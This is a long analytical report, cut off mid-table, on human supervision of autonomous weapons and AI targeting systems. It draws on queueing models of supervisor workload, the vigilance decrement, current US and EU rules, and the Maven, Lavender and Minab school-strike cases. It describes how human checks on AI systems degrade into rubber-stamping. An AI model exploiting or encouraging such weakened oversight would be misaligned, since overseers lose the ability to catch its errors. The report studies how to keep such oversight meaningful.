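# Human supervision of autonomous systems at high tempo: fatigue, vigilance and the limits of meaningful control

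## What human control asks of the person in charge

Human supervision of autonomous systems puts a person in charge of a machine that can choose and act by itself. The supervisor approves what the machine proposes, watches what it does, or has the means to stop it. Armies use supervisors for air-defence batteries and targeting software, and airlines, airport security, carmakers and software companies also depend on them. When critics object that such machines are dangerous, governments and manufacturers commonly reply that a human stays in control. The strength of that reply depends on the supervisor's condition and on the tempo, the number of decisions per hour that the system presents to its supervisors. Psychologists have measured since the 1940s how attention slips when people watch for rare signals, and sleep researchers know fairly well how a night without sleep affects reactions, but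 the rules for autonomous systems reflect almost none of this research.

Suppose a supervisor of armed drones is in the eleventh hour of a twelve-hour night shift. About every three minutes, the software marks an object on her screen as a target and proposes a strike. She has approved some two hundred proposals so far, all of them correct as far as she knows, and she approves the next one within four seconds. A human has formally authorised the strike, but the authorisation is real only if she could have refused. If the object had been an ambulance, she would have needed a fair chance of noticing, and her refusal would have had to reach the drone before it fired.

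### Meaningful human control

Real human control is usually called "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons law, brought the phrase into the debate from 2013 with a series of papers urging states to legally require such control over individual attacks. The phrase caught on quickly because diplomats could use it without any engineering knowledge and could set aside a stalled argument about where automation ends and autonomy begins. It was also vague enough to appeal to governments with opposed aims. By 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, had endorsed a principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but they have never agreed on what a person must do for control to count as meaningful.

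The philosopher Peter Asaro argued that anyone who decides on lethal force needs enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information. These conditions apply to a particular person at a particular post, so an inspector could check whether they were met on a given night. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven derived two requirements, tracking and tracing, from theories of moral responsibility. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the presence of civilians is a reason for the commander to hold fire, the system must hold fire when civilians appear. Tracing requires that, whatever the system does, at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

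A weapon could meet both requirements with nobody at the console, provided that its designers did their work well and an informed commander deployed it. That breadth helps lawyers and designers avoid placing all the blame on the last person to press a button, but it is less useful to an officer drawing up a duty roster. Tracing still matters for the night shift, because a supervisor too hurried or too tired to understand the proposal in front of her is unlikely to qualify as the person to whom the trace leads. If nobody else in the chain qualifies either, control has failed even though she pressed the button.

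A narrower definition is more useful for judging an actual post. Human control is meaningful when the person has the time, information, alertness and power to change what the system does.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers classify supervised systems by the supervisor's place relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. A system with a person in the loop waits for approval before it acts, one with a person on the loop acts unless the person stops it, and one with the person out of the loop acts with no one able to step in. If the supervisor falls asleep, a system with her in the loop does nothing, which is safe unless there is a threat to stop, such as an incoming missile, whereas a system with her on the loop carries out everything it had planned, including any mistakes.

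Weapons that can engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot are not new. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot batteries among those that can do so under defined conditions. Israel's Harpy NG, a munition that circles over an area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars, needs no operator after launch. Legal definitions often do not clearly distinguish systems that a person could stop from systems that nobody could. The *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill on military AI, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can identify, select, or engage targets" with no further human intervention. A weapon can meet that definition whether or not an operator is able to stop it.

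The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how the system is set up, but they are a poor guide to how much control a person has. A supervisor in the loop who receives a request every six seconds may well have less control than one on the loop who oversees two launches a day and has ten minutes to stop each. ARI argues that on-the-loop supervision collapses into "rubber-stamping" under realistic conditions, because people defer to the machine and decision times shrink. ARI is campaigning for a law, so the word "collapses" should be read with some caution; how far and how fast supervision degrades is an empirical question. But the same pressures also affect people in the loop, such as the supervisor who had given two hundred approvals over the night.

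### Time, information, alertness and power

Each part of the definition is a condition that a designer can build for and an inspector can test.

The supervisor needs **enough time** to look, compare, decide and act between the moment a proposal appears and the last moment at which a refusal still works. If three proposals are waiting, she has to divide her attention among them, so a window that is ample for one decision may be far too short for all three.

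**Enough information** means knowing what the machine proposes and on what grounds, and having an independent source to check it against. A supervisor whose screen shows only a red box labelled "launcher" can only accept the label or guess. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which three members of the House introduced in July 2026, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after enactment, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Supervisors also need the training Asaro requires, because a display is useful only to someone who has learned to read it and knows where the system tends to go wrong.

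Asaro's list and most others leave out alertness, presumably because their writers took it for granted. It needs separate mention because a supervisor may have a full minute and an excellent display and still fail to notice an ambulance.

**The power to stop the system** requires a control that works and a supervisor who is free to use it. The control will not work if an enemy has jammed the radio link. ARI calls jammed communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, but jamming also means that nobody can recall the weapon. A junior officer who expects a reprimand for every delayed strike has little power to stop the system, even if the control works.

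Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing to meet another. Better displays will not help a supervisor who is nearly asleep, and being rested does not help if there is no time to look at them.

Tempo can break these conditions in four ways:

- Overload: decisions arrive faster than the supervisor can examine them, so she skimps on each one or reaches some too late.
- Falling attention: after a stretch of watching for rare faults among routine events, even a rested person begins to miss them, an effect that psychologists call the vigilance decrement.
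- Sleep loss: a machine that works around the clock pulls its supervisors into long duties and night hours, and their reactions and judgement suffer.
- Over-reliance: a machine that is nearly always right gives people little reason to keep checking it, while the few cases it leaves to them are the hard ones, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 counted among the ironies of automation.

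Overload, waning attention, lack of sleep and too much trust in the machine look the same from outside, because in each case a human approves a bad proposal. The remedies differ, and some work against each other. Extra staff relieve overload, but if a commander doubles the number of supervisors and splits the proposals between them, each sees half as many faulty ones per hour, and rarer faults are easier to miss. Shorter watches help attention, but only sleep helps someone who slept four hours the day before. A rested supervisor with time to spare may still approve a proposal without checking it because the previous two hundred were fine. Her commander would have to give her a reason to doubt the machine, or evidence from outside it. An organisation that blames every lapse on tiredness, or every one on understaffing, will spend money on the wrong remedy.

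### What current rules require

The longest-standing American rule on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the directive does not demand manual control, only broader human involvement in how, when, where and why the military uses the weapon. On this reading, a commander can comply by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously, even if the commander is asleep when it selects its target.

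The directive's force comes mostly from its review process. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the process for urgent military need. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver within 30 days.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to write more of this into law in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" had lacked a clear definition, and the committee spelled out some of what the phrase involves. Human operators must be able to supervise the system and to intervene or end its operation. The system must have fail-safe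 mechanisms for manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and record how it selected targets. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The committee took substantial portions of its draft from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), whose title contains the same phrase. The draft also bars lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

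Most of the committee's language follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The bill sorts autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment", defined by how much harm a malfunction could do rather than by what the person must do. It would require personnel to "consistently monitor" every deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapon, but it sets no limit on how long one person may do this. The closest it comes to a time limit is a rule for the weapon, which must complete an engagement within a timeframe that matches its operators' intentions, or else stop or seek further input from them. At high tempo, each request for input adds a decision to the supervisor's queue.

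A more promising clause would require officials to verify, before fielding, that interfaces, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to let operators exercise judgment. An evaluator could insist on holding that demonstration at wartime tempo and in the tenth hour of a shift, although the clause does not require this.

The committee's draft, which reached the Senate on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is not law. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House markup would require the Pentagon to set guidelines for AI that recommends targets or engagements, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (Air & Space Forces Magazine). The House Armed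 Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Only that final text can bind the Pentagon, and only once it is enacted. The June draft is evidence of what one committee thought supervision should include.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk civilian AI, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people at borders, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Act exempts systems for exclusively military use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the machine, known as automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must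 separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

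There is no international rule yet. At the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, governments failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and delegates settled on a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red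 Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

Directive 3000.09, the operative provisions of the Coons-Reed bill and Article 14 set no limit on decisions per hour, length of watch or hours awake. The Arms Control Association's list of duties in the Senate committee's draft includes no such limit either. Of the four conditions, the rules best cover the power to stop the system, and they cover information reasonably well. They address time only indirectly. The closest they come to addressing alertness is Article 14's mention of automation bias, which concerns trust in the machine rather than tiredness.

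The American proposals also require less human control where tempo is highest. The Coons-Reed bill exempts operator-supervised weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they select and fire at materiel, such as missiles or drones, and not people. The House bill of July exempts missile defence. These exemptions are reasonable, since a ship's crew cannot deliberate over each of forty incoming missiles. Another exemption in the Coons-Reed bill goes further and allows weapons that no human continuously monitors, if the secretary of defense finds them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. This is a partial concession to those who doubt that a supervisor is always worth having.

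In one American proposal, ARI asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defences. This minimum would rule out the worst cases, in which the person has no time even to read the screen. But it would still permit one supervisor to approve 720 strikes an hour, or 8,640 in a twelve-hour shift, at any hour of the night and however little they had slept.

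## Count the decisions and the time each one needs

A rule such as ARI's five-second minimum is hard to judge without knowing how long a proper check takes and how many cases need one. Those two numbers and the number of supervisors on duty set the first limit on human control, even before considering attention, sleep or trust in the machine. If the checks need more time than the supervisors have, even supervisors who never tired would fall behind.

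### Utilisation and the queue

Suppose that L proposals arrive per hour, that each needs s hours of a person's time, and that c supervisors share the work. Utilisation, the share of their time taken up by decisions that have arrived, is then

L × s / c

The drone supervisor on the night shift received about 20 proposals an hour. If a proper check takes two minutes, she spends about 40 minutes of each hour checking, a utilisation of 67%. At 30 proposals an hour, her utilisation reaches 100%. Above that rate, the backlog keeps growing until proposals slow down.

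Delays become serious well before 100%, because proposals come in clumps and some take longer than others. Queueing theory, which telephone engineers developed in the early twentieth century to decide how many lines an exchange needed, gives a way to estimate them. The simplest model has one supervisor who takes cases in order. Proposals arrive at random, independently of each other, and the checks vary widely in length (they follow an exponential distribution). If u is her utilisation, a new proposal finds on average u/(1 − u) cases ahead of it, including the one on her screen. Each of those takes s on average, and the new proposal then needs its own s, so the average time from arrival to decision is

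s × u/(1 − u) + s = s/(1 − u)

At 70% utilisation a case therefore takes 3.3 times as long as the check itself, and at 95% it takes 20 times as long. For a two-minute check, the model gives these results:

| Proposals per hour | Utilisation | Average time to a decision | Share that take over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 8% |
| 21 | 70% | 6.7 minutes | 22% |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 37% |
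| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 61% |
| 28.5 | 95% | 40 minutes | 78% |

Going from 27 to 28.5 proposals an hour doubles the average delay. The last column matters if a refusal has no effect after ten minutes. A late decision may mean a missed target if the supervisor is in the loop, but if she is on the loop, the strike goes ahead before she has finished reviewing it.

The model overestimates waiting time when checks are all about the same length. If every check took exactly two minutes, the wait would be half what the model predicts, and a case at 95% utilisation would take 10.5 times as long as the check alone. The model underestimates waiting time when cases arrive in bursts. A group of drones that reaches a town may produce forty proposals in five minutes and then none for an hour, so the hourly average describes neither period well.

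Some cases cannot wait at all. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) considers self-driving cars that need a remote supervisor as they join a motorway. A car that finds every supervisor busy goes unsupervised. If a is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time per case, and there are k supervisors, the share of cars in that position is

(aᵏ/k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

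If there is enough work to fill 70% of one supervisor's time, and only one is on duty, 41% of the cars that need a supervisor will have none available. A second supervisor cuts that share to 13%, and a third cuts it to 3%. Sharing the work also helps. If ten supervisors share ten times as many cars, about 8% go unsupervised, even though there is as much work per supervisor as when one worked alone. A commander who assigns each supervisor a fixed set of vehicles loses that advantage.

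All of these results depend on setting s to the time that a trained and rested person needs to find an error when there is one. Someone has to measure that time, preferably separately for easy and hard cases. People under pressure shorten their checks, so a log of actual decision times can make almost any post look manageable. The night-shift supervisor approved her last proposal within four seconds. At that pace, 20 proposals an hour take 80 seconds, so a manager who calculated utilisation from her log would get 2% and might well give her more work.

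### Where the 70% ceiling comes from

Researchers who study supervisory control, in which people direct automated systems that handle the details, usually advise keeping utilisation below about 70%. Papers commonly trace the figure to William Rouse, a systems engineer who modelled human operators as servers in a queue, and to David Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers. In the best-known test, from 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 U.S. Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles at a time, in flight, while handling other tasks. With 16, their performance and awareness of the situation fell markedly. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70% utilisation was a valid threshold for predicting such a drop.

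This is thin support for a precise number. An experiment with three loads can show that performance drops somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles, but it can't distinguish a limit of 65% from one of 75%. The participants were also working on a simulation, not late in a long night shift. Utilisation in this research usually means time spent on tasks, so someone who is watching the screen and thinking hard may count as idle. The ceiling is a sensible planning margin, and the queueing model gives a separate reason for having one, but the evidence doesn't establish a sharp line between safe and dangerous workloads at 70%.

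The simple formula also uses a fixed s, whereas people speed up and slow down. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) surveys models in which a server's speed depends on how busy it has recently been, including models of human operators. If being busy makes a supervisor slower at each check, her utilisation rises further, and a load that looked sustainable in the first hour may not be by the third.

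*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) turns this into a rule for breaks. When an operator's utilisation u is above a threshold after a task, the software suggests a pause of τ × log(u/u*), where u* is the best utilisation level and τ describes how quickly the effect of recent work wears off. If τ were one hour, an operator at 90% would need about 15 minutes of rest to come down to 70%. The designer has to supply u*, so this kind of model cannot confirm that 70% is the right level.

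### How many vehicles one person can handle

Designers of drones and robots tend to ask how many vehicles one person can run, a number that robotics researchers call fan-out. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) gives the basic formula:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

NT is neglect time, how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and IT is interaction time, how long the operator must spend on it before leaving it alone again. A drone that needs 30 seconds of attention and then flies alone for 270 seconds has a fan-out of 270/30 + 1, or 10. While the operator deals with one drone, the other nine fly by themselves.

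An operator with ten such drones has no spare time, so fan-out is the number of vehicles at which utilisation reaches 100%. Under the 70% ceiling she should have seven. Even seven is optimistic, because the formula assumes that no drone ever has to wait for her. Operators take time to notice that a vehicle needs help and to remember what it was doing, and meanwhile other vehicles queue. Adding these waiting times to the 2008 paper's simulation reduced predicted capacity by as much as 67%.

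Published limits on how many vehicles one person can supervise vary widely. In the missile experiment, people coped with 12. Researchers at Coventry University found that one person could monitor five self-driving vehicles without being overwhelmed, though their study didn't include remote driving. *GURU* (2026), which describes how to supervise teams of aircraft, notes that U.S. civil rules still limit one person to flying one small drone at a time without a waiver. Most of the variation probably comes from the vehicles and the tasks, since a missile that needs a new target twice an hour is much less work than a car in city traffic.

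For this reason, a ratio of people to vehicles is a poor rule by itself. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a joint study by Oregon State University and the drone-delivery company Wing, argues that the ratio is unlikely to be the main obstacle to larger fleets of Wing's aircraft, which handle most of a flight without help. Wing has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. Thirty drones that each need one decision a day are less work than two that each need one every minute. An inspector learns more from the number of decisions per hour and the time each one takes than from the ratio.

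### A thousand targets in a day

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Air Force Times. US planners used the Maven Smart System, targeting software from Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, recommends weapons and ranks targets.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a reviewer needs 30 minutes per target to open a recent satellite image, compare it with an older one, search for public information about the building and check the list of protected sites, all thousand targets take 500 hours of work. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and some targets would need far longer. Finishing in 24 hours would require 20.8 people working without a pause. A seat, meaning a post staffed around the clock, takes several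 people to fill. With 21 seats, reviewers would be busy almost all the time, and with 30, about 70% of the time.

If the 30 reviewers shared a single queue, a target would wait less than ten seconds on average for someone to pick it up. With 24 reviewers, it would wait about four minutes. With 21, the average wait would approach three hours if the campaign continued long enough at that rate. A large team that shares its work therefore needs much less slack than a lone supervisor just to keep the queue short. It needs additional slack to handle surges and because people cannot concentrate every minute of a shift. If a third of the targets arrived in the first four hours, they would keep 42 reviewers fully busy, so a team of 30 would fall behind at the start of the war.

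How much checking a target needs depends partly on how often the software is wrong. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. The software has presumably improved since then, but at anything close to that accuracy, nearly every identification would need a full check.

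The 86-second figure does not measure how long a reviewer had for each target, because an army can prepare fixed targets such as bases and radar sites long before a war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a target list that the U.S. military has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. People would normally review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

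Preparation greatly reduces the number of seats needed. If reviewers spread the same 500 hours over two days, 11 seats would be enough at full utilisation and 15 at 70%. Over 30 days, a single seat could do all of it at 69% utilisation. But a check made a month or a decade before the strike only shows the building as it was then. Somebody still has to find out, shortly before the missile is launched, whether anything has changed. That last check may be brief, but it has to keep pace with the campaign.

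### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Armies cannot prepare in this way for targets they find during a war. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was male, even though a sample check had found the system wrong in about one case in ten. One officer, who described himself as a "stamp of approval", said he handled dozens of targets a day.

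The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and army directives.

Checking fifty people at 20 seconds each takes about 17 minutes of an officer's day. At half an hour each, it would take 25 hours, more than one officer could do. For the whole list of 37,000, the short check takes about 206 hours. The long one takes 18,500, roughly what ten analysts work in a year or 120 in a month. That is a lot of skilled labour in wartime, but a large army could provide it. If the officers' account is right, the short check could not find most of the machine's errors, because an officer who confirms that a suspect is male learns almost nothing about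 whether he is a militant. On this account, commanders accepted the check because they wanted targets sooner than careful reviewers could supply them.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war in Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other death counts are higher.

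The target data were out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. American military records still listed the site as a Guard facility. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but several news organisations with sources close to it agree on this point, and no other explanation has much support.

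The reason nobody corrected the record is less certain. In March, former military officials told Albergotti that people were to blame because analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. In July, CNN reported that officials had skipped repeated warnings, built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources said that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). One source added that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes, but the findings never reached the database.

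In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article openly hostile to the administration, summarises it. An analyst had spotted the changes at the school as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database. An order for a large assault in the last days of February left staff much less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. With Maven, work on target lists that had once taken them hours took minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence about the site, but it did not.

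CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts do not fully match. In CNN's, the software issued warnings and people skipped them, whereas in Bloomberg's, people relied on a warning that never came. Both could be true if the alerts belonged to a different program, or if they concerned old data in general and not this site. The remedy depends on what happened. Staff who skip warnings need more time, or a rule that blocks a strike until someone has dealt with the warning. If staff are instead waiting for a warning that the software was never designed to give, they need to know what it does not check. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine intelligence for inconsistencies.

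Maven's part in the strike looks larger now than it did in the spring. In March, the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) relied on New York Times reporting and judged that AI was unlikely to have been the main cause. Bloomberg's sources have since said that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some staff at Central Command, which runs U.S. operations in the region, trusted its recommendations too much. Recommending a site because of a faulty record is different from choosing a target independently, and no published evidence shows that Maven chose the school by itself. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

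No published evidence shows that the reviewers were tired, either. Long hours in the days before a war are plausible, but nobody outside the Pentagon seems to know how many people reviewed the list, how many minutes they spent on each target or how long they had been on duty. Without those figures nobody can calculate their utilisation, so overload remains a reasonable suspicion.

According to Erfan's summary, the Pentagon had cut the number of civilian harm prevention specialists at Central Command from ten to one, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site. As a rough estimate, if each specialist worked twelve hours a day for the two days before the war and spent half an hour on each target, ten people could have examined 480 of 1,000 targets, and one person could have examined 48. Even the full team would have had to choose which half of the list to examine, presumably starting with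 sites close to houses and schools.

Albergotti writes that a closer look at satellite images, or simply an internet search, could have prevented the strike on the school. That check would probably have been short. Searching for five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 83 hours, which eleven people could finish in one full working day. If that estimate is roughly right, the Minab strike had less to do with the limits of human speed than the 86-second figure suggests, and more to do with commanders not setting aside a modest amount of time for a specific check.

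At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure manual control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The Pentagon's report might settle some of the open questions. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, and in October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) relayed news that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November midterms. By 23 October the Pentagon had announced no release date.

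### One commander and a hundred robots

A set of American field trials seems to suggest otherwise. Between 2017 and 2021, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran the OFFSET programme, in which teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns on Army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two commanders at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and answered "Yes!"

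The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town from above. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan made up of group plays, such as surveying the outside of a building, which the programme called tactics. The commander started each phase of the plan and added plays as information came in. Software chose nearby vehicles with suitable equipment, and the vehicles planned their own routes, tried to resolve traffic jams and flew home when their batteries ran low. At the start of the busiest demonstration, eight plays launched dozens of vehicles. How often the commander had to act therefore depended far more on the number of plays and problems than on the number of robots.

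Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, and an algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3%, were above the threshold for overload. That is about half an hour out of 17 hours, mostly in short spells, the longest of which lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Overload was much more frequent under pressure. During the first 35 minutes of a demonstration for distinguished visitors, 16% of the estimates were above the threshold.

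The longest overload came the day after the demonstration, not with the largest swarm. The radio network kept failing while the commander was trying to get plays to work with 30 simulated vehicles. The commanders' accounts fit this. One said he felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them one by one, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. On another occasion the position data were at least half a minute out of date, and he described the team as "flying blind". The supervisor matters most when the automation fails, and the average workload from a day when it works is a poor guide to how many robots a person can manage then.

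The results are less general than the "Yes!" suggests. Both commanders helped to develop the system and used it for several hours every week. The work was overwhelmingly visual, but the headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues took the visual part of the workload from a model built for a different task. Stress probably raised some of the other estimates. Some of the "hundred robots" were simulated. In the demonstration shift, the commander deployed 74 physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the total for the shift reached 103 only after the team added 30 virtual ones. Two days later, when the team put 140 physical vehicles in the launch area, two commanders shared the work.

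They also had plenty of help from people who swapped batteries, watched for accidents and passed on radio messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles, including a commander who planned the mission and an operator who kept track of the swarm and reported to the commander. An army that counted only the person in the headset would badly underestimate the staff it needed.

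The commander had real control over where groups went, when a phase began and whether a play should stop, at least while the network worked, but much less over what the robots took to be an enemy. Printed tags that the cameras could easily read stood in for hostile fighters, civilians and bombs. The robot looked up each tag's number in a table, and the entry triggered the vehicle's response. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use, because the images were poor and vehicles kept losing contact. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system which had to recognise real objects would make more errors and could add to the commander's workload.

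With real weapons and people in the town, those identifications would most need a human check. If each of 100 robots reported a possible fighter every 20 minutes, and a supervisor needed one minute to examine each report, the swarm would produce 300 decisions an hour. That would keep five supervisors fully busy, or require eight if each were to be busy no more than 70% of the time. Those eight would have to decide whom the swarm was allowed to attack, though one commander could still direct its movements.

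## Set the length of a watch by how fast attention falls

Eight supervisors can keep up with such a swarm only if each examines the last report of the watch as carefully as the first. The queueing formulas hold the quality of a check constant throughout the watch, but the vigilance decrement often sets in within half an hour. The right length for a watch depends on how fast detection falls and on whether the decrement affects that post at all.

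### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to care, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 review from the U.S. National Research Council, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

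For a study published in 1948, Mackworth built a clock with a blank white face and a single pointer that moved one step every second. Now and then the pointer jumped two steps at once, and participants had to report it. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or one in every hundred movements. Participants watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them.

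Detection dropped by about 10% after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. It recovered fully after a half-hour rest. Other laboratories found a similar decline, though from different starting points. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces three curves from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. Detection falls from about 85% to 75% in one, and from roughly 70% to just above 50% in the other two. Across many kinds of task, the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. On very demanding tasks, it can start within the first few minutes.

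Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. In one condition, participants waited for instructions by telephone while they watched. After an hour, a single message encouraged them to try harder, and detection rose sharply. In another, participants were warned to expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone. This made no difference. Shalev describes the telephone message as motivating. Klein and Feltmate count the call as an interruption, and add that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The telephone condition alone cannot show whether the encouragement or the interruption raised detection, because both came in the same call. Telling people how well they were doing also reduced or removed the decline.

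### Reluctant to object, or unable to see

A supervisor who misses more faults may have become worse at telling faulty proposals from sound ones, or she may tell them apart as well as before but need stronger evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to this kind of monitoring in the early 1960s, separates these two causes.

Suppose that each proposal gives her an impression of how wrong it looks. Sound proposals produce a bell curve of impressions, and faulty ones produce a second curve of the same width, further to the right. Because the curves overlap, she has to choose a cut-off and object to everything beyond it. An objection to a faulty proposal is a hit, and an objection to a sound one is a false alarm. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves. Her criterion, c, is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint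 between them:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −2 for 2%. A higher c means she needs more convincing.

These invented figures show a fresh supervisor and three ways in which she might decline:

| Supervisor | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
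|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 0.30 |
| More reluctant to object | 70% | 2% | 2.6 | 0.76 |
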